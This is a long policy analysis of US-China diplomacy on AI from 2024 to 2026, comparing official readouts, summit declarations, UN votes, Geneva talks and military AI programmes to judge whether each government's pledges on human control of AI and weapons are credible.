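In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that the release of Anthropic's Mythos had given the talks some of their momentum. By her account, Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks exposed. If she is right, Beijing wanted the dialogue partly to protect itself from a real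 danger, not just for publicity.

### Washington: nearly the same words

The two governments' September texts are much closer. Both announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, another exchange around November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story, quotes both passages.

Officials probably agreed on the English wording together. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the channel as "bilateral", as the American text does. Xinhua's Chinese list has no separate word for "bilateral" in that phrase and begins the sentence with 双方同意, "the two sides agree". China's English text is therefore slightly closer to the American text than to its own Chinese version.

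The most obvious difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" throughout, while China wrote "AI". The other differences are small. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China said "in" November. The White House also reported that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while China reported that they had agreed to establish it.

The White House published first, posting *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) at 11.29 on the Friday night. Xinhua's list was on a Chinese news site a little over four hours later. The delay doesn't tell us much, and a report that night describing Beijing as silent would have been out of date by morning.

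Outside AI, the two governments emphasised different things. The White House reported that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Coal isn't among China's eight points, but one of them mentions that the countries were allies in the Second World War. A commentary on Shenzhen's main news site said this line was aimed at Japan. Its author took the AI point at face value and called dialogue between the two front-runners a blessing for humanity.

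On 24 September, according to a state television report, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held the first AI dialogue in New York, within the two countries' mechanism for trade talks. The officials who negotiate tariffs therefore also led the AI dialogue. That may help the dialogue survive, because both governments want the trade talks to continue, but neither man has authority over weapons.

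In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the Americans had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Two days before the White House talks, Trump had told the UN that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy were not fully consistent.

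In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), the commentator Wang Zhiyuan offers a Chinese explanation of the channel, tracing it to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. By his account, American special operations analysts used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already flying and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

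Wang notes that CNN's story ran on the 18th, the New York talks took place on the 20th and the announcement came on the 26th, Beijing time. He admits that neither government has connected these events. The timing might explain why the governments added a channel for incidents, but it can't explain the dialogue, which Guo had announced in May.

He is warier about how the channel will work. As of late September, he writes, it was still only a concept, and the two governments hadn't settled who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security. China wanted reciprocity so that Washington couldn't set the definition alone. This is the familiar Chinese worry about who writes the rules, applied here to an agreement that China itself had announced.

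### "Exactly where it is"

On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a major topic with Xi but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". "That is China's position also," he added. Hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's apparent openness to boundaries with Trump's resistance to guardrails.

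Trump was right that Beijing didn't want a slowdown. Xi's remark doesn't contradict this, because a government can develop AI as fast as possible and still promise that people will control it.

China had publicly backed the dialogue since May, but it wanted to change part of the existing arrangement, which included American restrictions on advanced chips. Roytburg lists loosening those restrictions among Xi's main requests that week. Trump also changed the arrangement, since his staff announced the incident channel the next day.

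Chinese officials were selective too. Xinhua's Chinese readout of the White House talks reports Trump as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, but it omits his post. He may well have said one thing to Xi and another to his followers. But each government had now presented the other's president as agreeing with its own. Trump claimed that China supported his hands-off approach, and Xinhua attributed views to Trump that were similar to Xi's.

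Roytburg thinks the contrast let Beijing pose as the responsible party. She also notes that Xi's phrase closely matched what speakers at the UN Security Council had said the day before. The phrase would have helped Beijing look responsible, but Chinese officials had been calling for human control since at least 2021, so Xi didn't need to borrow it.

### Shenzhen: an agreement that nobody wrote down

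The presidents met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's Chinese readout gives Xi one sentence on AI, in which he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's 安全 (safety or security) risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in reporting his remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI in reporting Xi's.

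Neither man mentions weapons in this account. Xinhua also reports human control as Xi's view, not as something the two sides agreed on. A few lines later, it uses stronger wording for a different subject, reporting that both sides (双方) had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), makes the same distinction.

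Bessent gave a different account on the business channel CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Reuters reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Neither government recorded such an agreement in a written statement.

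Bessent gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview. The first covers "any military decisions", while the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A missile battery that shoots down an incoming drone by itself would probably violate the first but not the second. Taken literally, the first might also be stricter than the Pentagon's directive.

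Even the broader version might not prevent much. In Wang's account of the Chinese cargo ship case, people were involved throughout. They read the chatbot's report, believed it and sent the aircraft, and the operation stopped only because another person checked the evidence.

Trump gave a different account on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Euronews had published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the day before. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to worldwide rules but not to a deal with China, though he didn't specify any rules. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

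The Chinese account does not include what Bessent described, and nobody outside the room can be sure why. The simplest explanation is that Xi repeated his general position on human control and Bessent took it as a statement about war. That would be an easy mistake, because the two countries use the phrase "human control" so differently.

Alternatively, the presidents may have discussed military use and Chinese officials may have chosen not to publish it. Xinhua names four Chinese officials among those attending, none of them from the armed forces, so the diplomats may have been reluctant to announce a rule for an institution they don't run. But five years earlier, China had publicly asked all countries to keep weapons under human control. It would have given up very little by repeating that position, which makes deliberate secrecy less plausible.

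Bessent had his own reason to announce the agreement on the role of humans in war, which let him report progress with Beijing without seeming to give up any of the American lead in AI. The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that Monday, and he assured viewers that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

Also on Monday, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed, exclusive small circles", according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Her answer and Xi's call for cooperation three days later were both aimed at the governments that Washington had not invited.

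### What a gap between readouts can show

Readouts are better evidence of what a government wants to be known for than of what its leader said in private. In May the White House wanted credit for exports. In September and November Xinhua wanted Xi to be seen as the leader who insists on human control. We can't tell from these readouts whether Trump worries about AI or whether Xi would hold back a useful weapon.

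A gap between the two governments' accounts can also reveal a real disagreement, but confirming one usually takes a second piece of evidence. Without the Chinese foreign ministry's later comment, the difference over the name "super intelligence" might have looked like a translator's habit. It would also be worth asking the ministry about Bessent's claim. If a Chinese spokesman confirmed that Xi had agreed to a rule on military decisions, he would be committing his government in public. If he only repeated that AI should serve humanity, the Americans would have good reason to doubt that they had a deal.

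A government's silence about an agreement proves very little about whether the agreement is being kept. The White House didn't mention the AI dialogue in May, yet it took place. Xinhua's Shenzhen readout omits the dialogue promised for November and the incident channel, but this doesn't show that either government has abandoned them. It would be more worrying if the governments kept publishing new promises without ever reporting on the old ones.

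The matching September wording is useful evidence that the two governments could agree on a text about AI. But negotiators can often agree on a sentence because it leaves out the difficult issues, and neither announcement of the incident channel named an office that would answer it.

### Why the nuclear sentence drew less suspicion

Commentators seem to have been less cynical about the Lima sentence than about most other restraint statements. The Lowy Institute commentary treated it as the one notable development in an otherwise familiar American readout, and criticized China for reluctance rather than deceit. MIRI listed it among promising signals. Even Ding and Jiang, who distrust American military AI in general, question whether such a promise will work but not Washington's motives for making it.

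The sample is small, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. Biden's officials had negotiated the Lima sentence and briefed reporters on it carefully, while Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement in a television interview. Still, some features of the sentence make a hidden motive less necessary to explain it.

Both governments published the commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control as a joint position, so neither could easily use it to make the other look irresponsible. The commitment doesn't preserve either country's lead, because neither is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without its leaders. Even a cynic can expect both governments to comply, because a president who cares only about his own power would still want to make that decision himself.

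The same features make the sentence a poor test of restraint. By Sullivan's account, neither country was about to do what it rules out, so neither had to give anything up. It covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves each military free to use AI for early warning, intelligence and advice to the president. Sullivan also told reporters he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it forward. China's September list and Xinhua's November readout don't repeat it. The Shenzhen readout's language on human control is broad enough to include nuclear weapons but doesn't commit anyone to a rule about them.

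## Whether conduct matches the declarations

People who distrust the other government's pledges usually point to its conduct. Chinese critics cite American votes and military operations, and American critics cite Chinese weapons programmes. Some of this conduct breaks a pledge, which is good evidence of insincerity. Much more of it only clashes with a pledge's tone, as when a country that preaches restraint buys more drones. That is much weaker evidence, especially if the pledge was vague enough to allow almost anything.

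### Seoul and A Coruña

Nearly 100 countries took part in the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Almost 60 of them endorsed its "blueprint for action", but China declined, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. The United States endorsed the blueprint.

GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes the endorsers' promise of "human control and involvement for all actions" connected with using nuclear weapons. Earlier that summer, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, had said that autonomous systems shouldn't get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should agree. To Americans, China seemed to reject that principle.

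China refused the Seoul passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted human control over the decision to use them. The Seoul passage is broader because it also covers actions that inform that decision, which would include early warning. China could reject that passage and still accept the Lima commitment without contradicting itself, so its refusal in Seoul is poor evidence that Beijing wants machines to launch missiles.

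Support had shrunk by the third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present (41 percent) signed the declaration, compared with about 60 percent in Seoul, and this time Washington refused too. Geopolitechs takes the figures from an article by Jin Liang in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee.

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told the summit about China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Much of his statement repeated the 2021 position paper, including its calls to give up absolute military advantage and keep weapons under human control. He also made promises about China's own conduct, which the position paper had avoided. He said China would continue with intelligentization but would not engage in an AI arms race and would "maintain policy transparency".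 In the ministry's account, he gave no reason for declining to sign.

Jin gave reasons for both refusals. He argued that Washington feared international rules would slow its deployment of AI and erode its lead, preferred to write rules with small groups of allies, and wanted to stay vague about autonomous weapons so that it could use them in "gray-zone" operations. China, he wrote, distrusted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and objected that nothing in the declaration offset the advantages of countries that had started early. But he added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it without "unreasonable rules".

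By Jin's account, both governments refused the declaration partly to preserve their freedom of action. He treats this as hegemony in the American case and as sovereignty in the Chinese one, which resembles the attribution error that Abbe describes. A country that is behind does have more to fear from a freeze, but this declaration could hardly have imposed one. It was non-binding, and Jin himself complained that its principles were too general to deal with autonomous weapons or battlefield misjudgment.

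He also pointed out that military AI is so secret that nobody could easily verify compliance, and that each government worries the other would sign and then cheat. This is a reasonable explanation for caution that doesn't require bad faith. But verification was just as hard in 2024, when the United States endorsed the Seoul text, so the change of president better explains why it refused the Spanish one.

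### Three votes in New York

The UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI on 1 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
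| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |

China presumably voted for the general resolution, since it isn't listed as voting against or abstaining, but it may not have voted at all. It abstained in the vote on nuclear command, according to a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies.

The United States had voted for a similar general resolution in 2024, when only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 Washington joined them in opposition. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the switch to Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the American delegation also argued that trying to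 determine AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

Washington's charge about sovereignty was severe for a plan to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva. It was also an odd choice, because Chinese diplomats have put sovereignty at the centre of their own AI policy.

In the resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly encouraged the Geneva negotiators to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement. China abstained, as it had when a United Nations committee voted on the subject in 2023. Abstaining fits poorly with China's boast that it was first to propose regulating military AI in Geneva, but China never promised to support every such text. It may prefer to keep the subject in Geneva, where one country can block a decision, but the Assembly was asking the Geneva group to do the work.

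The nuclear vote is the most awkward for both governments. The Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Australia's delegate had pointed out in the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the preamble supported existing commitments by China, France, Britain and the United States.

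The votes don't contradict the Lima pledge, which covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution is broader, and its preamble refers to concern about AI-driven decision-making throughout nuclear command, control and communications. Washington, Beijing and Moscow all emphasise AI's role in supporting command decisions, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, so none of them would want a rule that might limit that role. The American vote is harder to reconcile with the Seoul blueprint, which Washington had endorsed the year before and which also went beyond the final decision.

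A state can refuse to support such a text and still accept its main principle. In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate said humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but India abstained because states disagreed about the concepts and because AI might improve nuclear command. Russia said one reason it voted against the text was that "human control" has no agreed meaning.

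China may have abstained for reasons like India's, but its delegate's statement before the vote dealt only with a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament. The American delegate explained several other votes on 3 November without mentioning this one, and referred colleagues to a joint statement with Britain and France for the rest.

### Geneva in 2026

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries at the Geneva talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). If the usual consensus rule applied, neither Washington nor Beijing blocked the text, though either could have.

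The November conference disappointed countries that wanted a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five others had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but governments agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

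One day earlier, Bessent had announced the Shenzhen agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions. If the administration meant this as a rule, it could have proposed one to the diplomats meeting in Geneva. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

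The Associated Press quoted no criticism that named China. That may reflect better behaviour, but when decisions need consensus, one vocal objector can block them. Other governments with the same doubts can then stay quiet and let Russia or the United States take the blame.

### Which weapons China would ban

China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, from which the CISS experts took their two categories of autonomous weapon, gives an unacceptable one five characteristics:

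- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control for its entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics say that almost no weapon has all five characteristics. No sensible commander would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately, couldn't be recalled and might change unpredictably during the mission. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks.

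The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how narrow the category is. It circles over an area, looks for enemy radars and dives on them without human approval. Many people would call it an autonomous weapon. Even if nobody can call it back, it fails two of the five tests because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

The critics are right about the ban, but they tend to overlook how much China requires of acceptable weapons. People must always control these weapons and be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the laws of war. A Harpy that nobody can call back escapes the ban because it can distinguish between targets, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Many other real weapons could also be neither banned nor acceptable, including any that keep hunting after they lose their radio link.

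China could show that it takes the idea seriously by saying what it would do with those weapons. For now, it can support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons without giving up anything its forces are likely to want. Its arms programmes therefore don't contradict its position, but that consistency means little when the ban is so narrow.

### What the Chinese military is building

Open sources show a wide range of Chinese military AI programmes. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) summarises earlier research by Bresnick's own institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and by others, which found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. The PLA was also reportedly developing autonomous air, land, surface and undersea vehicles, as well as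 neural networks that could guide missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles.

The ambition behind these programmes is public. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs China's armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Some Chinese authors expect autonomous machines to replace many of the people on future battlefields.

Most of this is compatible with what China has promised. In the 2021 paper China left room for advanced weapons, and in A Coruña Li said that intelligentization would go on. An army can also take soldiers off the battlefield while officers elsewhere stay in control. Underwater vehicles would be a harder test, because most radio signals don't travel far through seawater. If the PLA armed one and let it attack while out of contact, nobody could suspend it during that time, but the 2021 paper and the 2022 definition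 require that someone be able to suspend it at any time.

Bresnick was mainly interested in what Chinese defence experts think is going wrong. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry engineers or researchers wrote 16.

Many of these authors thought China was behind the United States. They worried about poor military data, weak sensors, cyberattacks and losing communications in a major war. They also seemed to think the PLA's standards and its testing of new systems weren't rigorous enough. Many were wary of AI that soldiers couldn't trust, because it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side.

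The 59 articles add some military evidence to the case for Chinese sincerity, which otherwise depends heavily on civilian scientists. More than half came from people in or close to the armed forces, who were writing in Chinese for other specialists and so had little reason to feign concern for foreign readers. Their worries about testing also suggest that the American official who complained in 2023 about missing Chinese procedures may have been right to raise the issue.

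But the articles are old by the standards of this field, and their authors may not have known about secret programmes. Bresnick also counts some recommendations as signs of weakness, because Chinese authors can't safely criticise the army directly. That is sensible, though an author who recommends better sensors doesn't necessarily think the current ones are bad. Doubts about reliability can also delay a weapon without limiting its later use, since an army may field a drone as soon as it works.

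### The Pentagon and the companies

The American dispute of early 2026 was about who may limit the military's use of commercial AI. The Pentagon wanted companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

Jiang Bin, the spokesman for China's defence ministry, commented after reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access. He said that letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death would weaken ethical restraints and accountability, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*. He warned that the world of the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true". He also clearly implied that Washington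 was using its lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance and threaten other countries' sovereignty. The *Global Times* had reported that American forces used AI extensively in their offensives against Venezuela and Iran.

Jiang had a point about accountability. Companies publish rules for how customers may use their models, so people abroad can read those rules, and a restriction in a contract gives an outsider some standing to object. If the Pentagon removes those restrictions, people abroad have to rely on the Pentagon's own rules and its willingness to follow them.

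But the demand didn't break an American pledge. Washington never promised to let companies decide what its forces may do, and unrestricted access to a model doesn't cancel Directive 3000.09 and its standard of human judgment. The use of AI in Venezuela and Iran would break that standard only if people failed to exercise such judgment over the strikes. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the update weakened the standard, Chinese critics would have a much stronger case.

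Jiang's remarks are also useful evidence about China because he speaks for the armed forces, not the foreign ministry. He said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", so the military has publicly accepted the same principle. But he was criticising the United States at the time, and in TRT World's account he didn't describe any Chinese weapon or procedure. The word "excessively" also leaves room for AI that helps commanders decide faster, which Chinese military authors want.

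The Pentagon's next large step is an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target for it to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The United States has never promised to forgo autonomous weapons, and the Political Declaration is about managing them. One command could even make supervision easier than several scattered programmes. The command would be hard to reconcile only with Bessent's broader claim about "any military decisions". Chinese critics will probably still see the command as proof that American talk of responsibility was empty.

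### Which promises the governments have broken

The strongest case that Washington's conduct falls short of its declarations concerns diplomacy rather than weapons. States that endorsed the Political Declaration promised to promote its measures to the rest of the world. Washington stopped doing so under Trump, which broke that promise, though it was never legally binding. Washington also reversed its position on the UN's general resolution on military AI, but that broke no specific promise.

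A Chinese critic could fairly conclude from this that an American pledge may last only as long as the administration that made it. It's less clear that Biden's officials were insincere, because a different administration dropped their policy.

The case against Beijing is strongest on transparency. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions of the term were deliberately vague. Less than two years later, Li promised to "maintain" transparency, implying that China was already transparent. The promise was doubtful when he made it if he meant that foreigners can find out how the PLA tests its AI and who may approve its use, and it committed China to almost nothing if he meant only that the country publishes position papers.

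Li's promise to stay out of an AI arms race is harder to judge because he didn't define one. China can describe its programmes as modernisation or catching up, and the United States can describe its own as keeping its lead. Each government will probably consider its own spending defensive. Americans may reasonably doubt the promise given China's weapons programmes and Liu's hope of overtaking competitors, but they can't point to a purchase that broke it.

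Neither military's known conduct clearly contradicts a specific pledge about human control of weapons. That is partly because the pledges are so loose, so neither government deserves much credit for it.

### What secrecy hides

The comparison is also unfair to Washington because American conduct is easier to observe. The Pentagon publishes its main directive, American companies argue with it in public, and reporters get hold of its memos, so foreigners usually hear about changes in American policy. Chinese officers rarely leak, and Chinese companies don't openly fight the PLA over contracts. The list of known Chinese failures may be shorter only because China is better at keeping them secret.

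Outsiders don't know whether the PLA has an internal rule like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, or who would have to approve an autonomous weapon under such a rule. They also can't tell how many of the systems described in Chinese journals have moved beyond research. They know the American rule but rarely see how commanders apply it, or how long an operator spends checking a machine's recommendation before approving a strike. Both governments hide most of what AI does in their nuclear warning and command systems, where a mistake would do the most damage.

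Photographs and military parades would reveal little about whether either country's conduct matches its declarations. A drone that waits for an operator's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the need for permission.

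## What each side says would make the other's pledges credible

Foreigners can't inspect most military AI, so officials in Washington and Beijing have asked each other for less direct evidence of good faith. Scholars and former officials have asked for more, usually in greater detail. Their conditions don't bind either government, but they often clarify what vague official complaints mean in practice.

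### What China asks for

Chinese officials repeatedly object to American technology restrictions. At official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). When Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the move "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' "common understandings", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*. Neither statement names a restraint that China would accept if Washington eased its restrictions.

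The Chinese delegation in Geneva also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with standards based on "broad consensus". In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there, and China's ambassador spoke on closing the gap between rich and poor countries (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). The Dialogue is the kind of setting China asks for, though ten days later China founded WAICO outside the UN.

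Experts do better than officials at explaining China's demand for an equal part in writing the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that the two countries should exchange incident reports and testing methods. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

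Chinese critics also want an end to rules that preserve the American lead. Some say Washington seeks guardrails to constrain others when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by someone who has taken part in Track II talks. The record only partly supports this claim. Washington promoted norms in 2023, when it was further ahead, and voted against them in 2025 as the gap narrowed. The claim fits 2026 better, because Washington reopened talks when Chinese models were seven or eight months behind, according to two estimates from that spring.

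American officials who wanted to meet this demand would have trouble knowing how, because it concerns a rule's purpose, and almost any limit that takes effect while the United States is ahead will preserve some of its lead.

Domestic regulation is a condition that is easier to act on. Some Chinese experts ask why Washington doesn't regulate its own companies first if it is so worried about advanced AI. Americans in the Track II talks reply that California has a law on frontier models and that federal consumer-protection rules already apply.

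Many Chinese observers also doubt that American commitments last. They fear that Congress or a new president could abandon an agreement and then use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. This fear is reasonable, given what happened to Biden's policy on military AI. A statute would help, and the Senate committee's draft on human judgment is a small step toward one.

### What the United States asks for

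The clearest American request was also one of the easiest to grant. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman recount that American officials then publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, and hoped the Geneva talks would soon produce a Chinese commitment. That commitment came in Lima, six months after the talks.

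In 2023 a senior American defence official also implicitly asked China to publish its military AI policy, complaining that it hadn't explained publicly how it made sure its military AI worked safely. Zhu Rongsheng helped write the CISS report that dismissed this complaint, but he later proposed something similar. In a January 2024 article, translated in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, he and Wang Yifan suggested that both governments voluntarily become more transparent about their positions on military AI. However, a position is vaguer than a procedure, since a government can announce that it favours human control without saying which officer has to approve a weapon.

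American experts also care about who takes part in talks. Camp and Bachman propose an official dialogue on military AI that builds on the Lima agreement. They want more engineers and scientists in the unofficial talks, where most participants have come from foreign policy or the armed forces. A commentary on the website China-US Focus suggests that future official talks on AI safety may include the two defence departments.

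Verification is mostly an expert concern too. The White House statement on the Geneva talks doesn't mention inspections, but an agreement to limit AI models would be hard to trust without them. A full inspection would require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, training data and code. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and Geopolitechs expects such deep inspection to cross a Chinese red line. Inspectors could instead test a model just by using it, but a company could then hide its best model.

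Weapons are even harder to verify. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that nuclear weapons and other strategic forces are too sensitive for the two countries to share much about them soon. He would deepen the existing agreement on principles first, rather than rush into substantive military talks. This approach is prudent, but it delays the evidence Americans most want.

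### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold talks on AI risks. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was their co-chair, according to Geopolitechs.

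At the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese criticised American restrictions. Neither government's account reports a reply to the other's complaint. The Chinese account calls the UN the main channel, but the American account doesn't mention it.

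The usual explanation for the poor result is that the delegations didn't match. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In Project Syndicate, the China scholar Karman Lucero connects the choice of Chhabra and Center to Washington's focus on concrete risks it can manage directly.

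The lists of participants only partly support this explanation. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy rather than testing models. The more important difference was probably in who led the delegations, because a diplomat who manages relations with the United States will naturally treat AI as part of those relations.

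The White House statement does not list a defence ministry on either side. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's account mentions weapons. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the two delegations discussed military AI with no listed participant from the departments that would have to carry out a pledge.

Many Americans left the discussions dissatisfied. Geopolitechs reports that some complained privately that the talks had not seriously engaged with the risks of the most advanced models. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass called the attempt "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations.

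Most evidence of Chinese dissatisfaction comes from scholars, since the official account called the exchange "constructive". Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, reported that some people doubted the talks' value because Washington kept imposing restrictions. Sun and Zhang argued that Washington was unlikely to build trust by combining dialogue with "suppression". They also recommended preliminary meetings to settle each round's goals, which is almost exactly what Hass wants.

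The Geneva talks may have been less of a failure than they looked. Concordia AI's newsletter credits them with producing the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. If that is right, the one American request that China met was for a sentence that required very little of China.

### Whether the talks should limit development

Chris McGuire worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the new dialogue's goals should include safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

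McGuire would pair the talks with tighter export controls to widen the American lead as much as possible, according to the news site Domino Theory. With that lead, Washington could write the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. According to Geopolitechs, Americans might want China to have matching rules because government reviews of powerful American models before release would slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up.

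MacCarthy and Schonander reject the proposal because it treats the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. They think the two governments should first exchange technical knowledge on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They adopt Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government takes precautions for its own reasons, whether or not the other does the same. Their model is the Lima agreement. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its policy conditional on the other's.

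Their approach is easier to carry out and might well make some systems safer, but it does less to make pledges credible. If each government takes only the precautions it already wanted, the other learns what its rival considers prudent but not what that rival would give up.

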